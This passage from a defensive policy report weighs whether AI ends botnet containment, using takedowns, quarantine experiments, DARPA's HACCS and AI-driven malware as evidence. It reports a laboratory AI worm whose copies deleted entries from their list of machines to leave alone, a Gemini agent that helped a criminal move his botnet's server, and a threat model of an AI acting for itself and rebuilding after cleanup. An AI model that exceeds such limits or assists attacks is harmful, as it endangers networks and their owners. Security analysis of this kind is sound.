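The worm was noisy partly because its makers deliberately left out disguise, so the experiment cannot show how well such a worm would hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also finds the evidence stronger for adaptation than for covert operation. It adds that patching, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and dividing up the network would still block the worm's routes.

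Other tests of AI hacking have the same gap. AISI measures models on simulated networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview took over one of these networks in 3 of 10 attempts, which MalwareTech considers a poor result for the leading model at the time on an undefended network. A newer version of Mythos soon managed 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. But AISI concluded in May 2026 that its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended company systems. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI was already building tests with active defences.

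Over two weeks, AISI staff used frontier models to search a staging copy of the institute's research platform, which is a defended system. They found an unknown misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This suggests that well-defended networks also contain the kind of weakness an adaptive worm looks for. Staff were looking for faults to fix, so the exercise didn't test whether an intruder would have been caught.

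Some defences work even if nobody catches the worm in time. MalwareTech recommends dividing networks so that most machines cannot contact one another, and storing passwords where an intruder cannot read them. Either measure would have hindered the laboratory worm, which ran on an undivided network where it could collect passwords. For this reason, Guan and colleagues call their network layout a worst case.

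The experiment had no defenders, so it is a poor guide to what would happen in a well-run office. It is more realistic for the neglected devices that make up most botnets, because nobody is watching those either.

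## Takedowns, sinkholes and rebuilding after them

Defenders can cut a hijacked camera off from its operator even when nobody patches or watches it. A takedown cuts off many bots at once without help from their owners. The argument that AI would end containment rests on the assumption that takedowns work because operators rebuild slowly. If that is right, an AI that rebuilt within minutes would make takedowns nearly pointless.

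After a takedown, an operator needs a working server and bots that report to it. People can set up a new server within a day or so without AI. Getting the bots back can be much harder, depending on how they find their operator.

### Central servers and generated names

If the bots report to a central control server, defenders can ask for help from the companies that keep the connection working. The hosting company can switch the server off or hand it over to the police. The registrar of the operator's domain name can point the name at a sinkhole. A network operator can drop all traffic to the server. Lumen, an American network company, blocked more than 550 control servers of Aisuru and Kimwolf this way, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) reports that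 this took four months, an average of four or five servers a day.

If a takedown misses a few servers, the operator can use them to send the bots new addresses. Police therefore try to seize everything at once, which takes long preparation. ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* reports that Britain's National Crime Agency and its foreign partners spent nearly two years mapping Emotet's infrastructure. Investigators then took control of several hundred servers in one week.

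Some malware generates its own domain names, for example by computing a new list from the date each day. The bots try the names until one works. The operator can compute the same list and needs to register only one name. Seizing that name achieves little, because the bots will try different ones the next day.

However, the malware contains the method for generating the names, so defenders who reverse-engineer it (work out from the finished code how it operates) can also compute the future names and register or block them first. If the malware generates 1,000 names a day, they have to cover 30,000 a month, through registries in many countries. Defenders have managed larger numbers. *Global police smash huge online crime network (Update)* (2016) reports that the operation against Avalanche, a large botnet infrastructure, seized or blocked some 800,000 domains and shut down 221 servers.

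The law can be a bigger obstacle than the number of domain names. In March 2020, a US court let Microsoft take control of the infrastructure of Necurs, a botnet that used generated domain names. Microsoft's *New action to disrupt world’s largest online criminal network* shows that the order covered only infrastructure in the United States. Microsoft depended on partners in other countries for the rest.

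### Sality and peer-to-peer networks

Defenders can join a peer-to-peer botnet by imitating a bot, but they usually cannot give the other bots orders. Sality's bots, for example, accepted a new program only if it had a cryptographic signature that no one but the operator could produce. Defenders therefore couldn't tell the bots to delete themselves and had to break the links between bots.

CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the security company and its partners did this on August 31, 2026. Each Sality bot kept a limited list of "super peers", infected machines that others could reach directly from the internet. Every 40 minutes the bot checked whether its super peers still answered, raising the reputation of those that did and eventually dropping those that did not.

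CrowdStrike interfered with these checks so that the bots removed the real super peers from their lists, and then filled the gaps with sinkholes. It dealt with the super peers first because they carried orders to the other bots. Most of the other bots were behind firewalls or home routers, so CrowdStrike had to wait for each one to contact a sinkhole during a routine check, and then emptied that bot's list. Meanwhile, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against the web addresses from which the bots could have downloaded new programs. The malware stayed on the machines, but the operator could no longer reach them.

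Two weaknesses made this possible. A Sality bot accepted any machine that answered in the right format, so it could not tell a sinkhole from another bot. The operator also could not easily fix this, because Sality spread by attaching itself to program files, and a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. CrowdStrike found the bots behaving just as they had 20 years earlier.

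Sality therefore does not fit well with the view that slow adaptation keeps botnets contained. Its operator hardly adapted at all, yet it outlasted many botnets whose operators did. The malware kept infecting new files without any effort from him, and there was no central server to seize. In the end, he lacked a second way to reach his bots. Sality's one function was to install other programs on infected machines, so he could probably have installed one with its own control channel. For the last eight years, he mainly used Sality to install a program that redirected cryptocurrency payments, which earned him at least $150,000.

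Preparing for a takedown helps a botnet operator more than reacting quickly to one. An AI assistant would have made it easier for this operator to build a backup channel beforehand. But once CrowdStrike had isolated the bots, he could not send them anything, however quickly he or an AI could write it.

The defenders were slow too. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports that Europol traces the work to 2017. CrowdStrike says defenders had already used the same kind of technique against GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Kelihos in 2017. But applying it to Sality took extensive reverse engineering, and a CrowdStrike researcher called it the most complex botnet takeover the company had done. Sality may also have seemed less urgent than larger botnets, since it had only about 15,000 bots by the end. Kapko writes that it infected more than 11 million devices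 over its lifetime, but CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* says the 11 million were internet addresses. One device can use many addresses over time, so the number of devices was probably much lower.

Sality's operator is still free, and Martin notes that he may try to rebuild, as another botnet operator did. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies Pyotr Levashov, a Russian, as the main person behind Kelihos and two earlier botnets, Storm and Waledac. He kept building new botnets until police arrested him in 2017.

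### How long the effects last

The best-known estimate is that most botnet takedowns have minimal effect after about six weeks. It comes from Edwards and colleagues, who modelled how much spam each internet provider's network sent before and after takedowns. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) summarises their study. Takedowns that included a seizure seemed to work best in the long run.

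Ife and colleagues followed three malware operations that police and security companies targeted in late 2015. They used a year of download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week. After the takedowns, the operators moved their activity elsewhere or carried on despite them. Ife and colleagues warn that operators may revive a botnet in a form that is harder to take down if the takedown is incomplete or they escape prosecution.

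Sometimes the part of a botnet that defenders leave alone keeps running. The American government took down one cluster of the KV botnet in early 2024, but another cluster, JDY, survived. JDY had more than 1,500 devices in June 2026, according to Paganini (2026) in *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks*.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines rebuilding after police seized websites that sell DDoS attacks, often for a few dollars a month. On December 14, 2022, police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of these services, about half of those operating. They seized 13 more on May 5, 2023. The researchers visited the services every week, recorded visits to the seized domains, and compared four sets of attack data.

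| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks | 20–40% fewer, for at most about six weeks | no clear effect |

These operators were quick, and the study doesn't mention them using AI. Some kept spare domain names ready. Nine of the services in the second wave had also been in the first, and half of those were online within about an hour of registering a new name.

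The new sites that appeared after the first wave had 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones, so most customers did not return. An AI could perhaps have cut the 19 hours to a few minutes, but that probably would not have recovered many of the lost visitors.

The total number of attacks recovered anyway. The two largest services, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both waves, and new small services made up the difference. Even the six-week figure may overstate the effect of the takedowns, because attacks often decline around Christmas without one.

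AI might matter more for the 23 services that never returned. Some of their operators may have given up because starting again was too much trouble, and AI would make it easier. Others seem to have been afraid. One wrote that the income was risky and unsustainable because more police action was coming, and faster rebuilding would not have reassured him.

These services are an imperfect stand-in for botnets. Many of their attacks bounce traffic off badly configured servers, so an operator who loses his website does not necessarily lose any bots. The six-week figure in both studies is also partly a coincidence, since one measured spam and the other DDoS attacks. But in both cases the crime returned within weeks, so operators could already limit the effect of a takedown without AI.

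### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru was a botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices. When a takedown in August 2025 removed a competing botnet, RapperBot, Aisuru quickly expanded to fill the gap, according to FastNetMon. In the following months, Aisuru's operators built Kimwolf, which mainly infected Android TV boxes and could reach devices that a home router normally shields from the internet.

Defenders began to disrupt Kimwolf's control servers in December 2025. *Kimwolf Exposed*, a report by the Chinese security research group XLab, describes what happened on December 4. Some of the servers had gone down, and the bots that could not reach them tried another domain in their malware. XLab had already registered that domain, so for a short time many infected devices contacted XLab instead of the operators, although the malware on them still worked. XLab counted about 1.83 million bot addresses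 that day, its highest daily count.

The Hacker News (2025) quotes XLab as saying that unknown parties took down Kimwolf's control domains at least three times that month, though Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, counts two takedowns. By the end of the month, the operators had started using the Ethereum Name Service, a directory of names stored on a blockchain, which is a public ledger with copies on thousands of computers. The bots look up the control server's current address there, and no registrar can take the name away.

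On February 3, 2026, Unit 42 found a version with a further fallback. If the lookup failed, the bots tried a server on Tor, a network that can conceal a server's location. Unit 42 describes this as a direct response to the December takedowns. It also found 22 servers that shared a cryptographic key, all in one network in Saint Petersburg. The first had appeared on December 18 and the last on January 31.

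People took about two months to redesign the control system of a botnet with millions of bots, and they made the most important change within weeks. Unit 42 does not attribute any of this to AI. An AI might have done it in days, but it already seems doubtful that a capable group of human operators adapts slowly when defenders keep attacking it.

Adapting quickly also led to mistakes. In early February the operators tried to hide their servers in I2P, another anonymity network. The botnet was so large that it disrupted I2P for everyone else, and KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported this within about a week. An operator who wants to avoid attention would not choose to disrupt a network full of technically skilled users.

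Patching slowed Kimwolf's growth at about the same time. On January 2, the security company Synthient disclosed the weakness that let Kimwolf spread so fast. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the disclosure slowed the spread somewhat, but other botnets copied the method and competed for the same devices.

The seizures of March 19 came six weeks after Unit 42 had found the new version. Kimwolf's record-breaking attacks then slowed, and it broke up into more than 20 competing botnets, which suggests that blockchain names had not put it out of reach. Some bots may still have been running older versions. A name on a blockchain also has to lead to a real server, which somebody can seize or block. On the same day as the seizures, Canadian police searched the home of the alleged operator, Jacob Butler, and took his devices, as KrebsOnSecurity reported when police arrested him in May. Because the seizures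 and the search happened together, it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reported in August that the new version was running months after the seizures, and that it was unclear whether the original developers or someone else had made it. The evidence that the botnet survived is weaker than the headline implies, because Unit 42's dated observations of the servers all come from before March. A botnet with several fallback channels can also still be disrupted. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes a coordinated 2026 operation against a botnet with four separate channels designed to resist takedowns.

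Whether the same people came back hardly matters to the victims of DDoS attacks. The number of devices taking part in attacks grew several-fold in the months after March. In June, StormWall, which sells DDoS protection, claimed that the takedown had not improved the situation in Russia, according to CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026). The day after the seizures, FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) had already pointed to a new rival botnet. StormWall and FastNetMon both profit from concern about DDoS attacks, but their accounts fit what happened after RapperBot.

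The total therefore seems to recover mainly because new operators move in, and less because the old one rebuilds. If so, AI that lets many more people become operators matters more than AI that speeds up one operator's rebuilding.

### A server that moved in six minutes

The case of the Russian-speaking criminal and his Gemini agent is interesting because of that second possibility, although his botnet had only eight computers. TrendAI reports that firewalls and antivirus software had begun to block the tunnels his bots used to connect, so he decided to move to a different design. He first had the AI summarise the old system in a two-page guide. On March 23, 2026, he started the agent with a single instruction to study the migration.

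Between 12:42 and 12:48, the agent unpacked the server's code, started it on a rented machine and fixed two connection errors without the man's help. When he came back from a break at 14:20, no bots had connected. By 15:12 the agent had worked out that traffic was split between the old and new servers, and it told him to shut the old one down. He did, and at 15:22 all the bots were back.

The bots returned after 2 hours and 40 minutes. Once the man was back from his break, he and the agent needed a little over an hour, most of it to find out why the bots were missing. The bots' traffic was reaching both servers, so the man evidently still controlled the address they contacted. After a seizure, that address would have led to the police or to nothing.

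The episode is better evidence that AI lowers the skill an operator needs than that it speeds up the work. TrendAI estimates that an experienced developer could have written the code within a day, so the AI would have saved such a person perhaps a day's work. A person without that experience might not have managed it at all. Everything needed to run the operation fitted into three text files of about five kilobytes in total, which one criminal could send to another. TrendAI expects this to produce many more operators. That is plausible, but the files contain no bots, so each new operator would still have to infect machines. The agent in this case refused to build the self-spreading tool that would have made that easy.

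### What a faster rebuild is worth

The share of time an operator controls his botnet depends on whether the bots can find his new server after a takedown. Suppose defenders take the botnet down 90 days after each time he regains control. If the bots can't find the new server and he needs 30 days to rebuild, he is in control for 90 days out of every 120, or 75 percent of the time. If they can find it and he needs only minutes, the share rises to nearly 100 percent.

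Suppose that each takedown leaves him with 100 bots, and that he can infect machines until he has 100,000 again. At a continuous growth rate of 10 percent a day, this takes ln(1,000)/0.1, or about 69 days. His botnet is well below full size for most of the time before the next takedown. The table compares the average number of bots he controls in the two situations, counting him as having none while he rebuilds.

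| Time to rebuild the server | Share of time in control | Average size if the bots find the new server | Average size if he keeps only 100 bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 75% | 75,000 | 26,000 |
| 1 day | 99% | 99,000 | 34,000 |
| 6 minutes | nearly 100% | 100,000 | 34,000 |

Losing the bots shrinks this operator's botnet by about two-thirds, however fast he rebuilds the server. Taking 30 days to rebuild the server shrinks it by a quarter. The gain from AI also depends on how long he took to rebuild before. It is substantial for an operator who needed a month, but the DDoS services that returned typically did so within a day or two, and cutting the rebuild from one day to six minutes adds about one percent.

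More frequent takedowns help a great deal, provided that each one separates the bots from their operator. If defenders could strike 10 days after each rebuild instead of 90, an operator who kept his bots and rebuilt in minutes would still be in control nearly all the time. But an operator left with 100 bots after each takedown would have only about 270 when the next one came.

The 69 days depend heavily on the growth rate. In the fast-exploit case of the simple model, a small botnet grows by about 13 percent a day, and the same regrowth takes 52 days. In the slow-exploit case, the botnet shrinks and never regrows. A botnet that spread as fast as Mirai did at first could regain most of its size within a day. An operator who keeps 10,000 bots needs only 23 days at 10 percent daily growth. So if AI could help find exploits, or build fallback channels beforehand, that would matter more after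 a takedown than the six minutes.

Regrowth can also be slower than the formula suggests, because rivals may infect the devices a botnet's operator has lost and lock him out. The four botnets in the March operation all competed for the same devices.

### Which parts of a takedown AI can speed up

AI should help defenders most with reverse engineering. To learn how bots choose their domain names or check their peers, someone must reconstruct the logic of a compiled program, which is close to what models already do when they search programs for flaws. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes months of technical analysis, investigation and legal drafting before the GameOver Zeus takedown. If AI cut the analysis to days, defenders could act against more botnets, including small ones like Sality that may not have seemed worth the effort.

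Mapping the servers could also become faster. Unit 42 started with a few addresses, noticed that they shared a key, and found the other servers by searching for it. An AI could run many such searches at once and repeat them every hour. But an operator's AI could set up each server separately instead of copying one configuration, which would leave fewer links to find.

The legal steps are harder to speed up. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* lists police and prosecutors in four countries, as well as Europol and Eurojust, the European Union's agencies for police and judicial cooperation. The department's office for international affairs also had to help. A takedown that has to happen everywhere on the same day must wait for the slowest country. AI could draft the applications, but a judge still has to read them, and some servers, such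 as Kimwolf's in Saint Petersburg, are in countries that will not cooperate.

Arrests take time even when the suspect is known. KrebsOnSecurity publicly named Butler on February 28, police searched his home on March 19, and they arrested him on May 20. Against an AI acting for itself, defenders would have to rely on cutting off its bots and the machines it runs on.

Private companies can often act faster than the police. Lumen blocked servers on its own network month after month, and XLab only had to register a domain before anyone else did. KrebsOnSecurity reports that in November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes sold with the malware already installed. TrendAI recommends combining every server seizure with network blocking and continued monitoring for bots that try to reconnect.

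Continuous blocking seems more promising than a large operation every few months against an operator who can replace a server in six minutes. If software recognised and blocked each new server soon after the first bots contacted it, the operator would have to keep moving, and some bots might lose contact with each move. But Lumen can block only traffic that crosses its network, and an automatic system that blocks the wrong address may cut off a legitimate business. That risk is highest when the operator uses services that many other people also use. Kimwolf's bots, for example, contact legitimate public Ethereum services, which Unit 42 advises organisations to monitor for unusual traffic rather than block outright.

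Defenders also have another way to disrupt an operator who rents his AI from a company, because the company can close his account. The man in TrendAI's logs needed Gemini to write the server's code, start the server and find the fault that kept his bots from connecting. If Google had closed his account on the day of a seizure, he would have had to find another model before he could rebuild. No company could have cut him off this way if he had been running an open-weight model on his own computer.

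## Cleaning infected machines and keeping them clean

A takedown leaves the malware on the machines, so the operator regains control if he finds another way to reach them. Only removing the malware from each machine ends the infection.

How to remove malware depends on where it is stored. If it is only in a device's working memory, as Mirai usually is, a restart removes it. If it is in permanent storage, it runs again after a restart, so somebody has to delete it or reinstall the software. If the manufacturer can't do this remotely, the owner has to, and somebody has to tell them it's needed.

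### An experiment with quarantine

Internet providers can best reach the owners of infected machines, because they know which customer is using an address. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, found that about 87 percent of Mirai-infected addresses were in the networks of consumer broadband providers. They then worked with a medium-sized European provider to test the effect of warning its customers.

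The provider could quarantine an infected customer's connection. Customers who then tried to browse the web saw a notice about the infection, except on 41 approved sites, including those for antivirus software, webmail and online banking. They could end the quarantine themselves by describing on a form how they had fixed the problem.

Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned newly reported customers to quarantine, an email or no notice for 14 days. They also followed the provider's business customers and customers of its cheaper brand, neither of whom received notices. A customer counted as clean only if no sign of infection reappeared in the 21 days after the first 14.

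| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine worked, but email had no measurable effect. Only half of the emailed customers whom the researchers interviewed remembered getting the message. The groups were small, so the evidence for quarantine rests on about three customers still being infected, compared with 11 among those who got no notice. However, the provider had quarantined another 97 customers earlier in 2017, and 88 percent of them were also clean after 14 days.

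Most customers got rid of Mirai without being notified, probably because they happened to switch off or unplug their devices. Businesses are more likely to leave their devices on, which would explain their slower recovery.

These results fit poorly with the simple model's assumption of a constant cleaning rate. With a median of 66 hours, a constant rate would leave about 3 percent of customers infected after 14 days, but 26 percent of those who received no notice were still infected. So an operator could lose most bots within days but keep a substantial minority for weeks.

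Quarantine helps only if the provider knows about the infection. This provider relied on daily reports from the Shadowserver Foundation, which listed only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers could see on a given day. If it had quarantined a tenth of infected customers, the share clean after 14 days would have risen from 74 percent to about 76 percent, so better detection would have helped this provider more than a better notice.

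### Why so few customers were infected again

Only five of the 97 customers quarantined earlier showed signs of reinfection in the five months after the researchers finished tracking their recovery. That is surprisingly few, because restarting a device removes Mirai but doesn't fix the weakness that let it in.

In the laboratory, the researchers infected seven devices that still had their default passwords. A restart stopped the malware on all seven. When they reconnected the devices to the internet, six became infected again, after average times ranging from two to 47 minutes. (The paper gives the figure as five of six in its text, but lists seven devices in its table.) The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it refused all logins for 30 minutes after each wrong password.

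Some customers did more than restart a device. Of the 60 who remembered reading a notice, 22 said they had disconnected a device, 22 said they had changed a password and 23 said they had reset something. Only one mentioned updating a device's software. About a third of quarantined customers ran antivirus software on a computer, which does not clean an infected camera, but many of those customers also disconnected a device.

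These actions cannot be the whole explanation, because most customers who received no notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks. Çetin and colleagues call this a mystery. Some devices may have been connected to the open internet only briefly, since about 37 percent of the infections in the group without a notice disappeared from the data within an hour. Other malware, which the researchers could not detect, may also have taken over some devices and locked Mirai out. In that case the true re-infection rate would be higher than 5 percent.

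The high cleaning rates also depend on a restart removing Mirai, and the researchers expected the rates to fall once attackers found ways to survive restarts. In May 2018 the FBI advised owners of home routers to restart them because of VPNFilter, but part of that malware survived a restart. Storage and software differ between device models, so making malware permanent on many of them takes a lot of tedious work. AI could probably do much of that work, which would help operators keep bots they now lose whenever a device restarts.

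### Removal by the police

Police can sometimes remove malware from thousands of machines without waiting for their owners. In the three best-known cases, the U.S. Justice Department's announcements give the following numbers:

| Operation | What the authorities did | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Emotet, 2021 | Replaced the malware's next update with a police file | 1.6 million infected computers identified worldwide |
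| KV botnet, December 2023 | Deleted the malware from routers and blocked its connections | Hundreds of routers in the United States |
| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | Sent the malware its own command to delete itself | About 4,258 computers and networks in the United States |

The Emotet figure is not a count of cleaned machines. Infected computers fetched the police file from the seized servers as if it were an ordinary update. The file cut them off from the operators and, on April 25, 2021, removed Emotet, but not other malware that Emotet had already installed. The clean-up worked on the old bots, but Emotet returned that November, when its operators used TrickBot, another botnet, to install it on machines that TrickBot had infected.

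Most of the routers in the KV botnet were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received updates. The FBI could delete the malware but not fix the flaws. Restarting a router undid the FBI's blocks and left it open to infection again, so owners were advised to replace their routers.

Hackers working for the Chinese state used PlugX for spying. One version copied itself to USB drives, so an infected drive could reinfect a computer after the delete command had cleaned it.

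In the KV and PlugX operations, the FBI acted under American court warrants. Since December 2016, a single judge has been able to authorise remote searches of hijacked computers in many parts of the United States at once. The FBI tested its commands beforehand and notified owners afterwards through their internet providers. These warrants do not cover computers abroad, so the PlugX operation also depended on the French authorities, who were cleaning machines elsewhere.

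### Attackers with several ways back

An adaptive attacker can retake a machine even after its owner has correctly removed the malware and installed the right patch. During the first infection, the attacker may have copied the machine's passwords, infected another machine on the same network or noticed a second flaw.

Suppose a machine has five security holes, and a defender finds and closes each one with a probability of 90 percent. If malware can use only one of them, the defender keeps it out 90 percent of the time. If an attacker can use any of the five, the defender has to close them all, and the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. These figures are invented and assume that the defender misses each hole independently. In practice, one action can close several holes. Resetting a home router, for example, can make every device behind it unreachable from outside.

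Stolen passwords could make even the camera in the laboratory vulnerable. It stayed clean because Mirai had to guess the password and lost 30 minutes with each wrong guess. An operator who had recorded the working password in a list could log in on the first attempt without AI.

Guan and colleagues write that surviving copies of their laboratory worm "can re-compromise remediated hosts". This claim is part of their description of the worm's design, and they did not measure it. The test network had no defenders, so the worm never had to reinfect a machine that somebody had cleaned.

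The inference is still plausible because the copies shared every password they found, so a password stolen from one machine remained available after that machine was cleaned. They also skipped machines that other copies already held, so the whole worm could concentrate on uninfected ones. If every other machine had been infected and somebody had cleaned one without closing the hole, the worm would have reinfected it in seven or eight hours on average, at its pace of about three successful attempts a day.

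Cleaning the machines one by one would therefore fail against such a worm unless the cleaning were very fast. A company would do better to disconnect the whole network, change all the passwords, clean every machine and only then reconnect. This is expensive, but incident-response teams already do something similar after a serious break-in. The worm had no features designed to resist removal, so each copy might be easy to delete once somebody found it.

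Nobody can disconnect all the world's home networks at once, but most homes have few machines on which an attacker could remain. If a household's only infected device is a camera, throwing it away removes the infection. An adaptive attacker gains most from re-infection in offices, where many machines trust one another.

An AI acting for itself could return after a clean-up in the same ways a criminal could. It would need only one surviving copy with access to a capable model to start again, so the clean-up would have to include the machines running the model as well as the bots it controlled.

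### DARPA's cleaning agents

If attackers can re-infect machines within an hour, defenders might want software that cleans them just as fast. DARPA's Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS) programme set out to develop such software. Defense One's *DARPA looks for tech to wipe out botnets, cyberattacks* (2017) reported that it would enter networks "without getting permission from the unwitting owners".

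A HACCS operation would have had four steps:

1. Find networks that contain bots.
2. Identify the devices and software on them.
3. Use a known flaw to put a software agent onto the network.
4. Have the agent find the infected device and disable the malware.

The agent could enter the network through another device, such as a router, and move from there to the infected one. This helps because botnet operators often lock rivals out of devices they have taken, which would also keep a cleaning agent from entering directly.

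When DARPA launched the programme in July 2017, it set targets for three phases of 16 months each. By the last phase, the system was to cover 80 percent of all internet addresses, recognise botnets with 95 percent accuracy, and have 1,000 working exploits for known flaws. The developers also had to validate the agents on 10,000 simulated networks and prove mathematically that 95 percent of the agents' code was correct.

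An accuracy of 95 percent may be too low for software that breaks into other people's networks. Suppose that one network in 100 contains a bot and that the software is wrong about 5 percent of infected networks and 5 percent of clean ones. Among a million networks, it would flag 9,500 infected ones and 49,500 clean ones. More than four in five break-ins would be into networks with no bot to remove. The software would need a second check before it entered, such as seeing a device on the network contact a known control server.

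DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists about $57 million for HACCS for fiscal years 2018 to 2020. The money went to several contractors. Kudu Dynamics was among the first, with a $7.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security* (2018). DARPA planned tests in synthetic and contained environments, according to the budget document.

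It is unclear what the programme delivered. In July 2020 DARPA's acting director said that it was making strides, but gave no measurements (Munoz, *DARPA sees 'rich space' for advanced AI in cyber operations*). DARPA now lists HACCS as complete, and its page describes the programme's aims but no results. Some of the technology may have gone to agencies that do not discuss their work. HACCS is therefore evidence that a serious research agency thought automatic cleaning was worth trying, but not that it works on real botnets.

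### Safety and legal limits

People had tried releasing helpful worms before. In 2003, Welchia deleted another worm, Blaster, and downloaded Microsoft's patch, but its traffic clogged many networks. DARPA listed it among earlier efforts that were feasible in principle but "unreliable and unsafe".

HACCS therefore had stricter rules. Its agents could use only known flaws, and could stay on a machine to prevent re-infection only for a limited time. The developers had to keep side effects small and measure any they could not avoid. The programme covered power grids and factories, but whether an agent should act there was a separate question for the rules of operation.

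Even a small error rate matters when a removal program runs on a million devices. If it permanently disabled one device in 1,000, it would break 1,000 of them. Most would be cameras and routers that cost little to replace, but some could be in a clinic or a pumping station, and the people running the program might not know which.

DARPA left the legal framework outside the programme. The technology was for American agencies that already had the authority to use it, and DARPA described such action by private companies as risky and illegal. It also noted that most bots were outside American jurisdiction. A foreign government might reasonably treat an American software agent on its citizens' routers as an intrusion, even if the agent removed malware.

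### Whether AI makes large-scale cleaning practical

AI has probably solved much of the technical problem that HACCS faced in 2017. DARPA wanted 1,000 exploits, which would cost about $1 million at the price of Lee's Firefox exploits. That is less than a twentieth of what DARPA planned to spend on HACCS in 2020 alone. The laboratory worm spread through an unfamiliar network and installed software on most of the machines, which is close to what a cleaning agent has to do.

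But it did so unreliably, and some of its copies deleted addresses from the list of machines they were supposed to leave alone. A cleaning agent that behaved like this would be unacceptable. DARPA wanted its agents' code to be proven correct, and no one can yet do that for a language model's behaviour. It would be safer to have AI write and test a small removal program for each kind of device in a laboratory. Engineers could then check each program and send it to infected machines without the model. This would be slower than letting an AI agent improvise, but much faster than writing every program by hand.

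The need for warrants would slow cleanup further. The FBI obtained nine warrants over about five months for PlugX, an old piece of malware that did not change in response. If an operator changed his malware every day, police would need warrants that covered a whole botnet rather than one version of its code. Judges might approve such warrants for a limited period, but a permanent right to enter any infected machine would be much harder to justify.

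Providers and manufacturers can act sooner because they already have a relationship with the owner. A manufacturer can send an update, and a provider can quarantine a connection if its contract allows it. Çetin and colleagues doubted that many more providers would adopt quarantine, because they have little incentive to pay for it. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, and some threatened to leave.

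AI could reduce those costs without breaking into any devices. The provider could not tell customers which device was infected, and the researchers identified only 36 percent of the devices from outside. An AI assistant could ask a customer what is connected at home and compare the answers with the traffic. If the infected device seemed to be a camera, the assistant could explain how to reset that model and tell the customer to change the password before reconnecting it, because a restart alone leaves the old password in place. This would not catch an attacker who had moved to another machine in the house, but most botnets do not yet try that.

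## Changing the code to avoid detection

Defenders have to notice an infection before anyone can clean the machine, and they look at more than code to do so. People who argue that AI would end containment assume that defenders find infections by recognising code, which an AI could keep rewriting.

### What detectors look for

A file signature is a sequence of bytes or text that appears in a known piece of malware and, ideally, in nothing else. Antivirus programs compare files with long lists of signatures. The strictest kind is a hash, a number computed from the whole file that changes if any character in the file changes.

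Defenders also keep lists of known control servers and flag any machine that contacts one. Many companies run software on their office computers that watches for programs doing things like reading stored passwords or encrypting hundreds of files. Internet providers and researchers look for patterns in network traffic, such as a camera trying to connect to thousands of addresses, which is suspicious whatever code the camera runs.

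Polymorphic code completely defeats detection by hash, but it defeats other signatures only if it changes the part they match. It doesn't get around a blocklist of known server addresses, because a rewritten bot that contacts the same server is as easy to block as the old one. It also doesn't change the bot's behaviour, since by definition every copy does the same thing.

### Disguise before language models

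Viruses began changing their own appearance around 1990. Each copy encrypted most of its code with a new key and carried a short routine to decrypt it. Antivirus makers responded by running a suspicious program in a simulated computer until it decrypted itself, then scanning the decrypted code.

*The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this method from metamorphic code, which rewrites the program itself and so leaves no constant body to decrypt. The paper cites surveys which found that inspecting a file without running it is efficient but easy to fool, while running it is more reliable but takes a lot of resources on a large scale.

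Criminals can already buy services that disguise malware, and a language model has to compete with them. A model could still be useful, because writing a good metamorphic program used to take skill, and now anyone can ask a model to rewrite code. Malware could also request new code from a model after reaching a machine and inspecting it.

### Malware that uses a language model

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first malware the group had seen query a language model while running. The February 2026 edition added HONESTCUE. The May 2026 edition added malware padded with AI-written code and a fuller account of PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET discovered.

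| Malware | What the language model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Suggested new code to get past antivirus programs | Unfinished, and unable to break into a device |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Wrote the commands that collected documents and system details | Russian state hackers used it against Ukraine |
| HONESTCUE | Wrote the code that downloads and runs further malware | Probably a proof of concept |
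| PromptLock | Wrote scripts that search, copy and encrypt files | A research demonstration |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Wrote harmless filler code to surround the harmful part | Attackers linked to Russia used both against Ukrainian organisations |
| PROMPTSPY | Chose where to tap on an Android phone's screen to keep the malware running | Google found no copies in its app store |

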